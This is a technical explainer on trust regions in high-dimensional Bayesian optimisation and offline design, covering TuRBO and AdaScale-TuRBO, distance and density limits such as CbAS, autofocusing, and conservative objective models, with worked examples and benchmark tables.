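The failure tolerance is the number of consecutive failures that triggers a halving. Eriksson and colleagues set it to D/q, rounded up. *Rethinking Trust Region Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* (Tang and Paulson, 2026) gives the default as the larger of 4/q and D/q, rounded up, which differs only when there are fewer than four variables.

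The box is longer in directions where the surrogate changes slowly. Its side for variable i is L times that variable's length scale ℓᵢ, divided by the geometric mean of all the length scales, so the volume remains Lᴰ. If L = 0.4 and two variables have length scales of 0.5 and 2, the sides are 0.2 and 0.8.

A computer cannot draw a whole random function, so TuRBO draws the function's values at 100D candidate designs, up to 5,000, where D is the number of variables. With more than 20 variables, each candidate changes only about 20 of them from their values at the centre. When measurements are noisy, TuRBO centres the box on the design with the best predicted value, because the best measured value may be partly due to luck.

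TuRBO can also run several regions at once, each with its own Gaussian process. It draws one random function from each process and evaluates the candidate with the best drawn value across all regions, so more promising regions receive more evaluations.

### What a count leaves out

In the running example, where the surrogate predicts 2s and the true gain is 2s − s², a step of 1.9 has a predicted gain of 3.8 and an actual gain of 0.19. The ratio is 0.05, so the engineering rule would shrink the region. Under TuRBO's rule the step is a success, and two more successes of any size would double the region.

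A failure is also hard to interpret. The surrogate may be wrong within the box, in which case a smaller box should help. Thompson sampling may have picked a poor candidate by chance, or noise may have hidden a real improvement, and in either case trying again in the same box would be better. Or the centre may already be a local optimum, in which case the search should restart elsewhere, because a box can't produce an improvement unless it is large enough to include a better peak. In all three cases, TuRBO waits for several consecutive failures and then halves the box.

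The ratio test would be awkward to use here because Thompson sampling favours optimistic values. It picks the design with the best value under a function drawn at random from the Gaussian process, and on average that value is better than the design's true value. The ratio would therefore tend to fall below 1 even when the Gaussian process describes the uncertainty correctly. TuRBO also has less need than the engineering methods to shrink its box after each failure. It adds the failed design to the Gaussian process's data, so its next proposal can differ even if the box stays the same.

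A long failure tolerance makes the box less likely to shrink because of bad luck. If each proposal has an independent 5 per cent chance of improving on the best design, four in a row will fail 81 per cent of the time, but 60 in a row will fail only 4.6 per cent of the time. The chance that three in a row succeed is about 1 in 8,000, so at this success rate the box will eventually shrink and almost never grow.

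### The cost of a wrong region

With 60 variables and one design per batch, each halving takes 60 failures. If the surrogate is reliable only in a box of side 0.1, the search has to halve its starting box of side 0.8 three times, which takes 180 failed evaluations. Enlarging the box from 0.1 back to 0.8 can take as few as nine successes, but they must come in three unbroken runs of three, and each success can move the centre only a short way while the box is small.

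A region stuck at a local optimum wastes the most evaluations. Its side starts at 0.8 and falls below the minimum at the seventh halving, which takes it from 0.0125 to 0.00625. At 60 failures per halving, the search makes 420 failed evaluations before it restarts. A rule that halved the side after every failure would need only seven failures. But without gradients, an engineering method might have to run up to 60 extra simulations to rebuild its surrogate each time, which would bring the worst case to a similar total.

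Whether this is practical depends on the search's evaluation budget. Tang and Paulson allowed 500 evaluations for problems with 50 variables and 1,000 for problems with 100. Seven halvings would use 70 per cent of either budget, so TuRBO could restart at most once. Eriksson and colleagues allowed 20,000 evaluations for a problem with 60 variables, in batches of 100. A single failed batch halves the box in that setup, so seven halvings of a stuck region use 700 evaluations, or 3.5 per cent of the budget.

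### TuRBO's original tests

Eriksson and colleagues compared TuRBO with other forms of Bayesian optimisation, evolutionary search and classical local methods. One of the local methods, BOBYQA, uses a trust region with a quadratic surrogate.

| Problem | Variables | Evaluations | Batch size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling two robot hands that push objects | 14 | 10,000 | 50 | TuRBO best, with 1 or 20 regions |
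| Planning a rover's path | 60 | 20,000 | 100 | TuRBO best, with 1 or 20 regions |
| Fitting physical constants to astronomical data | 12 | 2,000 | 50 | TuRBO with 5 regions best, then BOBYQA, then TuRBO with 1 region |
| Controlling a lunar lander | 12 | 1,500 | 50 | TuRBO best, with 1 or 5 regions |
| Ackley function, a standard test with many local optima | 200 | 10,000 | 100 | TuRBO with 1 region best |

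On the robot problem, TuRBO with one region reached an average reward of about 9.4 after 2,000 evaluations. An earlier large-scale Bayesian method had a reported median of 8.3 after 30,000. On the astronomy problem, TuRBO with one region sometimes settled on a poor local optimum, which is why five regions did better. On the rover problem, 50 restarts ended at designs that were far apart and differed in quality.

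Eriksson and colleagues also compared local and global surrogates on the robot problem. They sampled 200 designs in each of 20 boxes of side 0.4, then fitted one Gaussian process to all 4,000 designs and another to each box. The local models predicted held-out results better in all 50 repetitions, with an average log loss (a measure of prediction error) of 1.174 against 1.284, although each was fitted to only a twentieth of the data. The fitted settings varied widely between boxes, which supports the argument against using one set of length scales for the whole space.

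### Rescaling the surrogate with the box

Tang and Paulson show that shrinking the box can degrade the surrogate by bringing the designs inside it closer together. Random designs in a box of side L lie roughly L√(D/6) apart, where D is the number of variables, so if the length scale stays the same, their correlation depends on both L and D. The table shows the effect for 60 variables and a squared-exponential kernel.

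| Side of box | Correlation with a length scale of 0.5 | Length scale that keeps the correlation at 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.000003 | 1.27 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.16 |

In the largest box, the surrogate treats designs as unrelated and cannot generalise from one to another. Tang and Paulson call this model too complex because it allows for almost any function. In the smallest box, the surrogate assumes that all designs have similar values, so it can smooth over real local variation. Halving the box to make the surrogate more reliable can therefore make it too smooth.

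Their remedy, AdaScale-TuRBO, makes the expected length scale proportional to L√D. Halving the box's side length also halves the expected length scale, so the correlations stay the same. They impose this through a prior, a distribution over plausible length scales that the data can override. The last column of the table shows the most probable length scale under this prior.

The diagnosis assumes a fixed length scale, but TuRBO refits its length scales as it runs, and a good fit could correct the problem. Tang and Paulson reply that the fit is unstable when there are about as many length scales as measurements. In their experiments, AdaScale-TuRBO found better designs than the original TuRBO on three standard test functions with many local optima, each tested with 50 and with 100 variables, and on the 60-variable rover problem. A version of TuRBO that changed only the prior, scaling it by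 √D, did about as well as the original on the test functions, so the gain appears to come from the box size. The advantage persisted when the starting boxes had sides of 0.4 or 0.2. But each comparison used only ten runs, and the rover was the only practical problem.

Kiroriwal, Pfrommer and Beyerer (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization with Fisher Information Geometry*, change the shape of the box. Their method, FITR, uses Fisher information, which measures how quickly the surrogate's predicted distribution changes as a variable moves away from its value at the centre. For a normal prediction with mean μ and variance v, the Fisher information for variable j is

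Gⱼ = (∂μ/∂xⱼ)²/v + (∂v/∂xⱼ)²/2v².

The side for that variable is proportional to 1/√(Gⱼ + ε), where ε is essentially the average of G over all the variables. This makes the box narrow along variables in which the prediction changes quickly. With D variables, adding ε limits the longest side to at most √(D + 1) times the shortest, or 7.8 times when D is 60. Unlike TuRBO's formula, this one works for surrogates that have no length scales, such as some based on neural networks.

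On nine problems with 11 runs each, FITR had a better average score than a version of TuRBO with improved restarts on six and a worse one on three. Its largest gain was on the rover problem, where lower scores are better. FITR averaged −3.58 (standard error 0.19) and the TuRBO version averaged −2.63 (standard error 0.55). Treating the runs as independent, the difference does not exceed two standard errors on any of the nine problems, so the results do not establish that either shape is better.

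Kiroriwal and colleagues also changed the counters, requiring ten successes before each doubling and capping the failure tolerance at 20. With 60 variables, the cap reduces the number of failures before a restart from 420 to 140. They used the same counters for both methods, so the comparison does not show whether the new counters helped. They tried replacing the box with a limit on KL divergence, but the search then explored too little and performed worse.

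### Whether the search needs a region

Hvarfner and colleagues argue that ordinary Bayesian optimisation fails in high dimensions because of its length scales, and that a trust region is unnecessary once these are set correctly. They make the expected length scale proportional to √D, where D is the number of variables. The most probable value is 0.5 with 6 variables, 1.6 with 60 and 16 with 6,392. At 16, the length scale is far longer than the range of any single variable, so the surrogate is nearly linear in each one.

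With this change, ordinary Bayesian optimisation matched or beat TuRBO on four control problems with 12 to 32 variables, including the lunar lander and robot problems from TuRBO's original tests. It also ranked first or second among all methods on five problems with 124 to 6,392 variables, including designing a car and controlling a simulated humanoid.

Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, go further by using a linear surrogate. They prove that an ordinary linear surrogate always sends the search to the boundary of the space, as the straight line in the running example does. To prevent this, they map each design onto a sphere and fit a linear function there. With 1,000 evaluations, this method matched the best existing methods, including TuRBO, on problems with 60 to 6,392 variables.

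The running example suggests how the mapping can replace a region. For one variable, a linear function on the sphere can take the form 2s/(1 + s²/a²), where a is the scale of the mapping. This has the correct initial slope of 2, but it peaks at s = a. With a = 1 the search stops at the best design, but with a = 3 it stops at s = 3, where the true gain is −3. The scale therefore limits the step as a radius would, and a bad value causes the same harm. But the search refits the scale to all the measured values, while TuRBO resizes its box using only whether each batch produced an improvement.

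A search can also stay local without a trust region. On two problems, Doumont and colleagues measured the shortest path through all the designs each method had tried. The path was about as short for their method as for a squared-exponential surrogate, and much shorter than for an ordinary linear one. On most problems, their surrogate was less accurate than the squared-exponential one on randomly spread designs, but about as accurate on the designs the search went on to choose. Hvarfner and colleagues look for the best value of the acquisition function from 512 points spread over the whole space and another 512 near the best design so far.

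Hvarfner and colleagues also dispute the claim that an uninformed surrogate makes the search explore too much. They prove that expected improvement then prefers designs close to the best one found so far. If that design's value is one standard deviation above average, the next design must have a correlation of at least 0.54 with it. With a length scale of 0.5, the two can be at most 0.55 apart, whereas random designs with 60 variables are about 3.2 apart. The proof does not cover Thompson sampling, which Eriksson and colleagues used for all the Bayesian methods in their tests, so each claim may be correct for the rule it concerns.

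The comparisons on the largest problems are also a weak test of TuRBO's resizing. Each halving takes at least as many failed evaluations as the problem has variables, whatever the batch size. With a budget of 1,000 evaluations and the default tolerance, TuRBO can shrink its box at most twice on a problem with 388 variables and never on one with 6,392. It may do poorly on these problems because the box could not adapt in time.

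Hvarfner and colleagues expect local methods to remain better when the true objective behaves differently in different parts of the space. Tang and Paulson found an advantage for local methods even without such differences. They generated test functions with 50 and 100 variables from Gaussian processes whose length scale was the same everywhere, between 0.05 and 0.2. AdaScale-TuRBO beat both the √D prior and the linear surrogate in nearly every case, and its lead over the original TuRBO was largest when the length scale was shortest. Such functions vary too quickly for a few hundred measurements to describe them globally, and they violate the smoothness assumption that methods without a region rely on. Tang and Paulson did not test AdaScale-TuRBO on the car or humanoid problems, where that assumption had worked well.

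## Offline design: staying near the data by distance or density

Engineering trust regions and TuRBO both rely on measuring new designs during the search. Offline optimisation has no such measurements, so the team cannot compare actual improvement with predicted improvement or count successes and failures. It must choose the size of the region from the existing data before the search starts, and it learns whether the choice was good only after someone makes and tests the final designs. Held-out records can show how accurate the surrogate is near the data, but not further away.

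The region also has to stay near the data. An engineer can move its centre after each accepted step because a simulation has just confirmed the new centre. Offline, no simulation does this, and limiting each step does not limit the total distance moved. Twelve steps of 0.25, for example, take the search to s = 3. Offline methods therefore restrict the region to designs that are close to the recorded ones or probable under a model of the data.

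### A limit on distance from the data

In *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design*, Fath Lipaei, Ghaemi and Sabzikari (2026) used a distance limit in a search for glider wing designs. They simulated 150,000 combinations of wing shape and flight condition with Tornado, a fast program that ignores air viscosity. They trained five neural networks on 73,000 of these combinations and used their average prediction as the surrogate.

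Fath Lipaei and colleagues measured distance using 12 features of each combination, such as span and airspeed, and rescaled each feature by its spread in the training data. A combination's support score is its average distance to the 20 nearest training examples. They calculated this score for 15,000 held-back combinations and set the limit at the 95th percentile, 1.381. The search therefore excluded combinations as isolated as the most isolated 5 per cent of the held-back ones. The percentile acts as the trust region's radius, and they do not claim that 95 suits other problems.

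They also made the predictions pessimistic. Each one had an interval, and a wing had to meet its lift, stability and load requirements at the unfavourable end. The interval's half-width was 3.34 times the disagreement among the five networks, plus a small allowance for cases where the networks agree too closely. They used the held-back combinations to choose a multiplier just large enough for all 14 outputs used in the search to fall inside their intervals 95 per cent of the time.

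The search tried 16,384 wings at three speeds each, and 2,998 met every requirement. Fath Lipaei and colleagues simulated 20 of these at all three speeds. All 60 simulations met the requirements, and in 58 of them all 14 outputs fell inside their intervals. In the other two, the drag coefficient at the lowest speed was slightly above the top of its interval, even though both cases were within the distance limit.

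These simulations support the procedure as a whole but provide little evidence about the distance limit. On its own, the limit rejected 2,966 wings, but all except 79 also failed another requirement, and nobody simulated those 79. The intervals had a much larger effect, since 9,409 wings would have qualified on the average predictions alone. The distance limit had little effect because the search stayed within the ranges of span, sweep and other variables used to generate the training data. The final check also used Tornado, so it tested agreement with the simulator, not with real wings.

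### Checking validity only where a design operates

A surrogate may be reliable for a given wing shape in some airflow conditions but not in others, and those conditions change as the wing manoeuvres. *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (Affinita, Xu and colleagues, 2026) optimises a small glider's wing together with its flight path. The surrogate, NeuralFoil, is a neural network that imitates XFoil, a standard program for computing the airflow around wing sections. It gives each prediction a confidence between 0 and 1, which falls as the input moves away from the training data.

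Affinita and colleagues require high confidence only in a list of conditions, which they update as the wing changes. Requiring it in every possible condition would reject good wings because of conditions they never meet, and a fixed list could miss some that they do meet.

1. Compute the best flight path for the current wing in each launch condition.
2. Take a 32 × 32 grid of angles to the airflow and Reynolds numbers (a measure that depends on airspeed and wing size). Keep the grid points within 0.1 of the flight paths, in rescaled units.
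3. Require a confidence of at least 0.6 at each of these points.
4. Adjust the wing to improve the predicted result, subject to this requirement, and repeat.

The threshold of 0.6 acts as the radius, and the distance of 0.1 adds a margin for conditions the next wing might meet. Affinita and colleagues do not derive either value.

They tested the requirement by removing it from a task in which the glider had to land in the shortest distance. The predicted cost fell 17 per cent, from 192 to 160, but the wing section was a third as thick as it was long, and its upper surface crossed its lower one. XFoil produced no answer at 92 per cent of the conditions near the flight path. At the rest, the surrogate's median error was 13 per cent, compared with 3.5 per cent when the requirement was in place.

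Unlike the glider-wing study, this test compares searches with and without the confidence requirement, and the difference is clear. However, it covers only one task, and because the average confidence with the requirement was 0.97, it does not show whether 0.6 was a better threshold than 0.5 or 0.8. In another task, gliding as far as possible, the average distance still rose from 24 to 60 metres, according to XFoil, with wings that met the requirement.

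### Conditioning a model of plausible designs

Distance is harder to define for proteins, where changing one position in a sequence can matter more than changing ten others. A generative model offers an alternative. It learns from examples which designs are common and can produce new ones like them. Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, fit such a model to the surrogate's training designs and use it as a prior, p₀(x). The surrogate supplies P(S | x), the probability that design x meets a target S. Bayes' rule combines the two:

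p(x | S) = P(S | x) p₀(x) / P(S).

A design is probable under this distribution only if the surrogate predicts that it will succeed and it is plausible under the prior. The method, CbAS, approximates the distribution with a second generative model, the search model q(x).

1. Start with a search model equal to the prior.
2. Draw designs from the search model and predict their values with the surrogate.
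3. Set a temporary target at a chosen percentile of these predictions, without going below the previous target.
4. Give each design a weight equal to its probability of meeting the temporary target, multiplied by p₀(x)/q(x).
5. Refit the search model to the weighted designs and return to step 2.

The temporary targets are needed because good designs are rare. If one design in a million from the prior meets the final target, direct sampling takes about a million draws per success. Keeping the best tenth in each round instead reaches designs that rare in six rounds.

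The ratio p₀(x)/q(x) keeps the search near the data. If the search model produces a design 100 times as often as the prior would, the ratio divides that design's weight by 100. Brookes and colleagues had earlier published a version without a prior, which they consider sufficient only when the surrogate is certain to be unbiased. They also note that some reinforcement learning methods limit the KL divergence of each update but not the total distance moved.

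In the running example, suppose the prior for s is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v, and the surrogate predicts 2s with a standard deviation of 1. The team asks for a specific predicted gain T, a form of target that CbAS also allows. The conditioned distribution is then centred on 2vT/(4v + 1).

| Standard deviation of prior | Centre when T = 4 | True gain there | Centre when T = 12 | True gain there |
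|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 1.2 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | −3 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.64 | 4.8 | −13.44 |

The width of the prior and the target gain both act as the radius, controlling how far the design moves from the data. With a prior standard deviation of 0.5, a target gain of 4 leads to the best design, but a target of 12 leads to s = 3. The prior makes distant designs less probable without ruling them out, so a high enough target outweighs it.

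The surrogate's stated uncertainty also matters, because overconfidence weakens the protection that the prior provides. If the stated standard deviation were 0.1 instead of 1, a target of 4 would put the centre at about 1.98, where almost none of the gain remains. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020) warn in *Autofocused oracles for model-based design* that uncertainty estimates also become unreliable away from the training data.

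Other methods use the density more directly. Fannjiang and Listgarten mention one that scores a sequence partly by its likelihood under a model of the training data, which pulls candidates back towards common sequences. With a normal prior, subtracting c times the negative log-density is the same, up to a constant, as subtracting the distance penalty λs² with λ = c/(2v). The best move again has length 1/λ, so c sets the radius. Brookes and colleagues describe another, in which a generative model repeatedly retrains on its own best outputs, a few at a time. How far the model moves from the data depends on how many rounds it runs, and they see no clear way to choose when to stop.

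### Retraining the surrogate as the search moves

CbAS keeps the same surrogate throughout. Fannjiang and Listgarten propose autofocusing, which retrains it after each update of the search model. The dataset does not change, but each recorded design xᵢ receives the weight

wᵢ = q(xᵢ)/p_data(xᵢ),

where p_data is the density of the recorded designs. Records similar to the designs under consideration then count for more. The aim is a surrogate that is accurate where the search is now, even if it becomes less accurate elsewhere.

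Suppose the recorded values of s in the running example follow a normal distribution centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A straight line fitted to all the records has a slope of 2. If the search model has the same spread but is centred on m, the reweighted line has a slope of 2 − 2m. The slope falls to zero when m reaches 1, and the search stops at the best design. An engineer would get the same slope by simulating the design at m, but autofocusing gets it from the few old records nearby.

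The effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², measures how many records effectively carry the weight. It equals the number of records when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when one record has nearly all the weight. In the example, 1,000 records have an effective sample size of about 370 when the search is centred on 0.5, and about 18 when it is centred on 1, which is too few for a surrogate with many parameters to learn much from.

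Fannjiang and Listgarten suggest flattening the weights to wᵢ^α, where α ranges from 0 (ordinary training) to 1 (full autofocusing). In the example, flattening trains the line for a search centred on αm instead of m, so its slope is 2 − 2αm and the search stops at 1/α. Lowering α therefore makes the surrogate less noisy but also lets the search go further. With α = 0.5, the effective sample size at m = 1 rises from 18 to about 370, but the search continues to s = 2, where the gain is zero.

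They also suggest skipping the retraining when the effective sample size is too small. This protects the surrogate from a noisy fit but does not stop the search. If the team stopped retraining at m = 0.5, the line would keep a slope of 1 and the search would follow it indefinitely. Autofocusing therefore works best alongside a limit such as the CbAS prior, which also keeps the weights from becoming too uneven. Fannjiang and Listgarten report that autofocusing improved CbAS's results and did no harm where it did not help.

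It helps only if reweighting can fix the surrogate's errors. A quadratic surrogate would have learned the curve in the example from the unweighted records. Fannjiang and Listgarten also show that the predicted success rate would be trustworthy if the gap between true and predicted probabilities of success were small on average over the search model's designs. They do not know how to estimate that gap, so a team cannot use it to decide when to stop.

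### Where nearness and accuracy come apart

All these methods assume that the surrogate is more accurate for designs similar to the data. The glider-wing study gives this assumption some support. To cover 95 per cent of the held-back combinations, the intervals had to extend 2.85 times the networks' disagreement for the half closest to the training data, but 5.96 times for the most isolated 5 per cent. Distance therefore helped to predict the size of the errors beyond what the networks' disagreement could show.

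The same study shows that distance alone does not determine accuracy. Fath Lipaei and colleagues also fitted a linear surrogate, whose typical error on ordinary held-back combinations was 0.25 standard deviations of the predicted quantity. Their chosen surrogate, which used neural networks, had an error of only 0.06 on 12,000 combinations deliberately taken from extreme parts of the design space. The linear surrogate's error near the data was thus about four times the neural networks' error at the extremes, but a distance limit would be the same for both surrogates.

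More than half of those extreme combinations (7,163) lay beyond the distance limit. Even if they accounted for all of the squared error, their typical error would be at most 0.08 standard deviations. The limit would have excluded thousands of combinations that the surrogate predicted well. Its error on them may have been three times its error on ordinary combinations, but a designer who needs only a rough ranking could accept an error of that size.

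The amount of data matters as well as its location. In *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks*, Fadhel, Tran and colleagues (2026) trained a surrogate on decreasing fractions of 8,000 examples of a four-variable test function. The error in its predicted slopes at 2,000 test points rose sharply as the examples became fewer. A percentile limit would loosen as the data became sparser, because it always admits the same share of held-back designs. Cutting 8,000 examples to 80 in four dimensions roughly triples the distance between neighbours, so the search could go about three times as far from the data even though the slopes would be less reliable.

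A density model can also give a high score to a design unlike any in the data. Suppose each of the 100 positions in a sequence independently contains the letter A with probability 0.6 and B otherwise. A typical sequence has about 60 As, but the most probable sequence is 100 As in a row. It is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 As, although a dataset of realistic size would contain nothing close to it. To predict its value, a surrogate trained on typical sequences would have to extrapolate by about eight standard deviations in the number of As.

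A distance limit would not catch this case either, because the row of As differs from a typical sequence at 40 positions, while two typical sequences differ at 48. Brookes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have found pathologies in some generative models, but did not observe any in their own work.

For some problems, no amount of typical data is enough. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a proof about a class of convex functions with values between 0 and 1. A manageable number of samples is enough to predict these functions with a small average error, but no algorithm can use such samples to guarantee a value much closer than 0.5 to the minimum, whatever distribution they come from. The location of the minimum depends on how the variables divide into groups, and the samples almost never reveal the critical part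 of that division.

Qian and colleagues prove that some searches can succeed even if the surrogate is not accurate everywhere. Gradient descent on a convex function, for example, works if the surrogate's slopes are accurate along the path the search takes. Affinita and colleagues' rule similarly checks the surrogate only in the conditions a wing will meet. But a confidence score is only a proxy for accuracy, and without new measurements a team cannot confirm that the surrogate was accurate along the path.

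### When a tight limit excludes the better designs

If the best designs lie outside the data, a limit tight enough to guarantee accuracy may exclude every design worth finding. Fadhel and colleagues note that Design-Bench, a widely used set of offline test problems, takes its data mostly from low-value designs. Both they and Dao, Tran and colleagues (*ROOT*, 2025) therefore try to guide the search out of the data instead of pulling it back.

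Both methods fit Gaussian processes with various settings to the recorded designs and use the prediction curves as practice problems. The curves are quick to evaluate at any design, so they can supply examples of poor designs and better ones. ROOT trains a generative model to turn the poor designs into the better ones, then applies it to the best recorded designs. Fadhel and colleagues' method, OptBias, climbs and descends each curve for a fixed number of steps. It trains a surrogate to match the slopes along those paths, fine-tunes the surrogate on the real data, then follows the surrogate's slope from the best recorded designs.

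The Gaussian process limits how far ROOT and OptBias move from the data, although neither method sets an explicit limit. ROOT uses the squared-exponential kernel, so its practice curves flatten a few length scales from the data and offer no better designs there. The length scale therefore affects how far from the data the practice examples lead. In OptBias, the number and size of the steps also limit the distance.

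Both methods assume that functions which agree with the true objective near the data will also lead to good designs further away. In the running example, 2s and 2s − s² differ by at most 0.01 when s is between −0.1 and 0.1. If the recorded designs all lie in that range and the measurement noise is larger than 0.01, the two functions fit the data about equally well, even though 2s keeps rising while 2s − s² starts to fall after s = 1.

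## Offline design: training a surrogate to be pessimistic away from the data

Limits on distance or density keep the optimiser away from the surrogate's errors but do not correct them. Another approach is to train the surrogate not to predict high values far from the data. Conservative objective models (COMs), introduced by Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, do this with a training penalty. The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, where a similar penalty lowers the predicted value of actions that the data does not cover.

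COMs need no density model of the data. AIhub's *designs from data offline black box optimization via conservative training* (2021) describes such models as difficult to use because they have to be accurate in the tails of the data, where a search for better designs must go.

### Finding overestimates and lowering them

Training a COM involves running the optimiser's gradient ascent on the surrogate and lowering the predictions for the designs where it ends, because the surrogate is most likely to overestimate those designs. Each round of training has four steps.

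1. Take a recorded design x₀ with measured value y.
2. From x₀, take T = 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current surrogate. Call the end point x_T.
3. Adjust the surrogate to lower its prediction at x_T, raise its prediction at x₀, and bring its prediction at x₀ closer to y.
4. Repeat with other records, climbing the adjusted surrogate.

After training, the search starts from the best recorded design and takes 50 steps up the finished surrogate.

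Step 3 reduces the loss

α (E[f̂(x_T)] − E[f̂(x₀)]) + ½ E[(f̂(x₀) − y)²],

where f̂ is the surrogate and E denotes an average over the records. The last term is ordinary regression. The weight α sets how strongly training discourages higher predictions at the climbed designs than at the recorded ones. If α is too small, the overestimates survive. If it is too large, every move away from the data looks bad and the search stays where it started.

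The loss raises predictions on the data because lowering them at x_T would otherwise lower them at nearby records too. In *Conservative Quantum Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Sotirov, Paine and colleagues (2025) tested the two parts of the penalty separately, using a small quantum circuit as the surrogate. On a one-variable test function with ten records, they needed both parts to find good designs that differed from the records.

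A simplified case shows what the penalty does. Suppose the surrogate could take any value at each design independently, and the climbed designs stayed fixed. The loss would then be smallest at

f̂(x) = y(x) + α(1 − μ(x)/p(x)),

where p is the density of the recorded designs and μ is the density of the climbed ones. With α = 0.1, the prediction falls by 1 at a design that is 11 times as common among the climbed designs as among the records. It rises by 0.1 at a record that no climb reaches. COMs therefore penalise a density ratio, much as CbAS does, but they never have to estimate it. Where there are no records at all, this formula has no lower limit, and a real surrogate stays finite there only because a network's predictions cannot change arbitrarily fast between one design and the next.

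### How the gap limit, step size and step count set a region

The right α depends on the scale of the objective, so a value that suits one problem can be far too large for another. Trabucco and colleagues therefore rescale all designs and measured values to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They then fit the records as closely as possible subject to

E[f̂(x_T)] − E[f̂(x₀)] ≤ τ.

The limit τ is the largest gap allowed between the surrogate's average prediction for the designs reached by climbing it and its average prediction for the recorded designs. The gap is in standard deviations of the measured values. The limit was 0.5 for every continuous task and 2.0 for every discrete one, such as choosing a DNA sequence.

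Training adjusts α automatically by adding 0.01 times the amount by which the gap exceeds τ. If τ is 0.5, a gap of 1.5 raises α by 0.01 and a gap of 0.2 lowers it by 0.003. The ratio test in engineering also adjusts caution automatically, by comparing a prediction with a measurement. The COMs rule uses only predictions, so the gap can meet its limit while the surrogate is still wrong.

In the running example, suppose the records lie around s = 0 and the surrogate is a straight line. Without a penalty, the line has a slope of 2, and 50 steps of size 0.05 take the search to s = 5, where the true gain is −15. The gap limit forces a flatter line, so T steps of size η move the search a distance of √(Tητ). A penalty of λs² with λ = 1/√(Tητ) would stop the search at the same distance.

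| Steps, T | Step size, η | Gap limit, τ | Move | Equivalent λ | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.4375 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 1.6 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

COMs have an implicit trust region, whose radius depends on all three settings. Quadrupling any one of them doubles the distance the search moves. With τ = 0.5, the value Trabucco and colleagues chose for continuous tasks, the search moves 1.12 and keeps 99 per cent of the possible gain. This high percentage is luck, because nothing in the method depends on the true curve.

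A similar bound applies to curved surrogates. A small step moves the design by η times the slope and raises the prediction by about η times the square of the slope, so the squared distance covered in T steps is at most about Tη times the rise in the prediction. If training meets the gap limit, the average squared distance is at most about Tητ.

For continuous tasks, Trabucco and colleagues set the step size to 0.05√d, where d is the number of variables. With 60 variables, the typical move is then at most about 3.1, while two random records are about 11 apart. With 5,126 variables, the figures are 9.5 and 101. These bounds apply to the average record, but the final search starts from the best record, which may move further.

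The search uses the same number of steps as training because the penalty acts only on designs that the training climbs reach. If the team in the example trained with 50 steps and τ = 0.5 but searched with 100, the search would continue from 1.12 to 2.24 because the line keeps rising. The true gain at 2.24 is −0.53.

A neural network surrogate can be trained to predict lower scores away from the data, as in conservative objective models (COMs). On the two tasks where Trabucco and colleagues varied the number of search steps, the designs found using COMs kept high true scores as the search grew longer. With an ordinary surrogate, the true score rose but soon fell, which is over-optimisation.

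Trabucco and colleagues also varied τ on two tasks and reported that a higher value made the search more stable. This seems to conflict with their constraint, in which a higher τ allows a larger gap and makes the surrogate less conservative. The paper's published code, *design baselines*, labels the setting of 0.5 an "overestimation limit". That label agrees with the constraint, and so does the definition in Sotirov and colleagues. Either the description of the experiment reverses the direction of the effect, or a looser limit did help on those tasks.

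Sotirov and colleagues found little difference between τ = 0.1 and τ = 1 on a two-variable function with 20 records. By the square-root rule, a tenfold change in τ changes the maximum move by a factor of only about 3.2.

### What the lower-bound proof covers

Trabucco and colleagues prove that, for a large enough α, the surrogate does not overestimate the climbed designs on average:

E[f̂(x_T)] ≤ E[f(x_T)],

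where f is the true objective. The proof compares a training step that includes the penalty with one that does not. It shows that the penalty never raises the average prediction at the climbed designs, and that a larger α lowers it by more.

The result assumes that the true objective changes at a limited rate and that the surrogate can change much faster, since otherwise the surrogate could not fall quickly enough outside the data. The climb must also include some random noise so that it could in principle reach any design. The proof uses the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that treats a very wide network's predictions as a linear function of small changes to its weights.

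Even if the assumptions hold, the guarantee applies only to the average over the climbed designs. Suppose the surrogate underestimates nine climbed designs by 1 and overestimates a tenth by 8. The average prediction is still below the average true value, but if the search returns the tenth design, its true value is 8 lower than predicted. The bound for the single design that the search returns therefore includes an extra allowance, which grows with the distance from that design to the other climbed designs and with how fast the surrogate can change.

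The proof gives no minimum value for α, and the practical method uses whatever α meets the gap limit. In the running example, with 50 steps of 0.05 and a limit of 0.5, the surrogate predicts a gain of 0.5 where the true gain is 0.99, so it is a lower bound there. With a limit of 2, it predicts a gain of 2 where the true gain is −0.53. The bound holds only for limits up to about 0.82, and finding that threshold requires knowing the true curve.

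### Results on seven design tasks

Trabucco and colleagues tested COMs on seven tasks from Design-Bench. Each method proposed 128 designs per task, and its score was the true value of the best one, averaged over eight runs. A score of 1 matches the best design in the full dataset, which includes designs the methods did not see, and 0 matches the worst. The table gives the scores listed in *design baselines*. The ensemble method uses the average prediction of several separately trained networks as its surrogate.

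| Task | What the method designs | Best record | Plain gradient ascent | Ensemble average | CbAS | COMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductor | Chemical formula | 0.399 | 0.518 | 0.499 | 0.503 | 0.439 |
| Ant | Shape of a four-legged robot | 0.565 | 0.291 | 0.444 | 0.879 | 0.944 |
| D'Kitty | Shape of another four-legged robot | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.892 | 0.892 | 0.949 |
| Hopper | Controller for a hopping robot | 1.000 | 1.035 | 1.586 | 0.141 | 2.056 |
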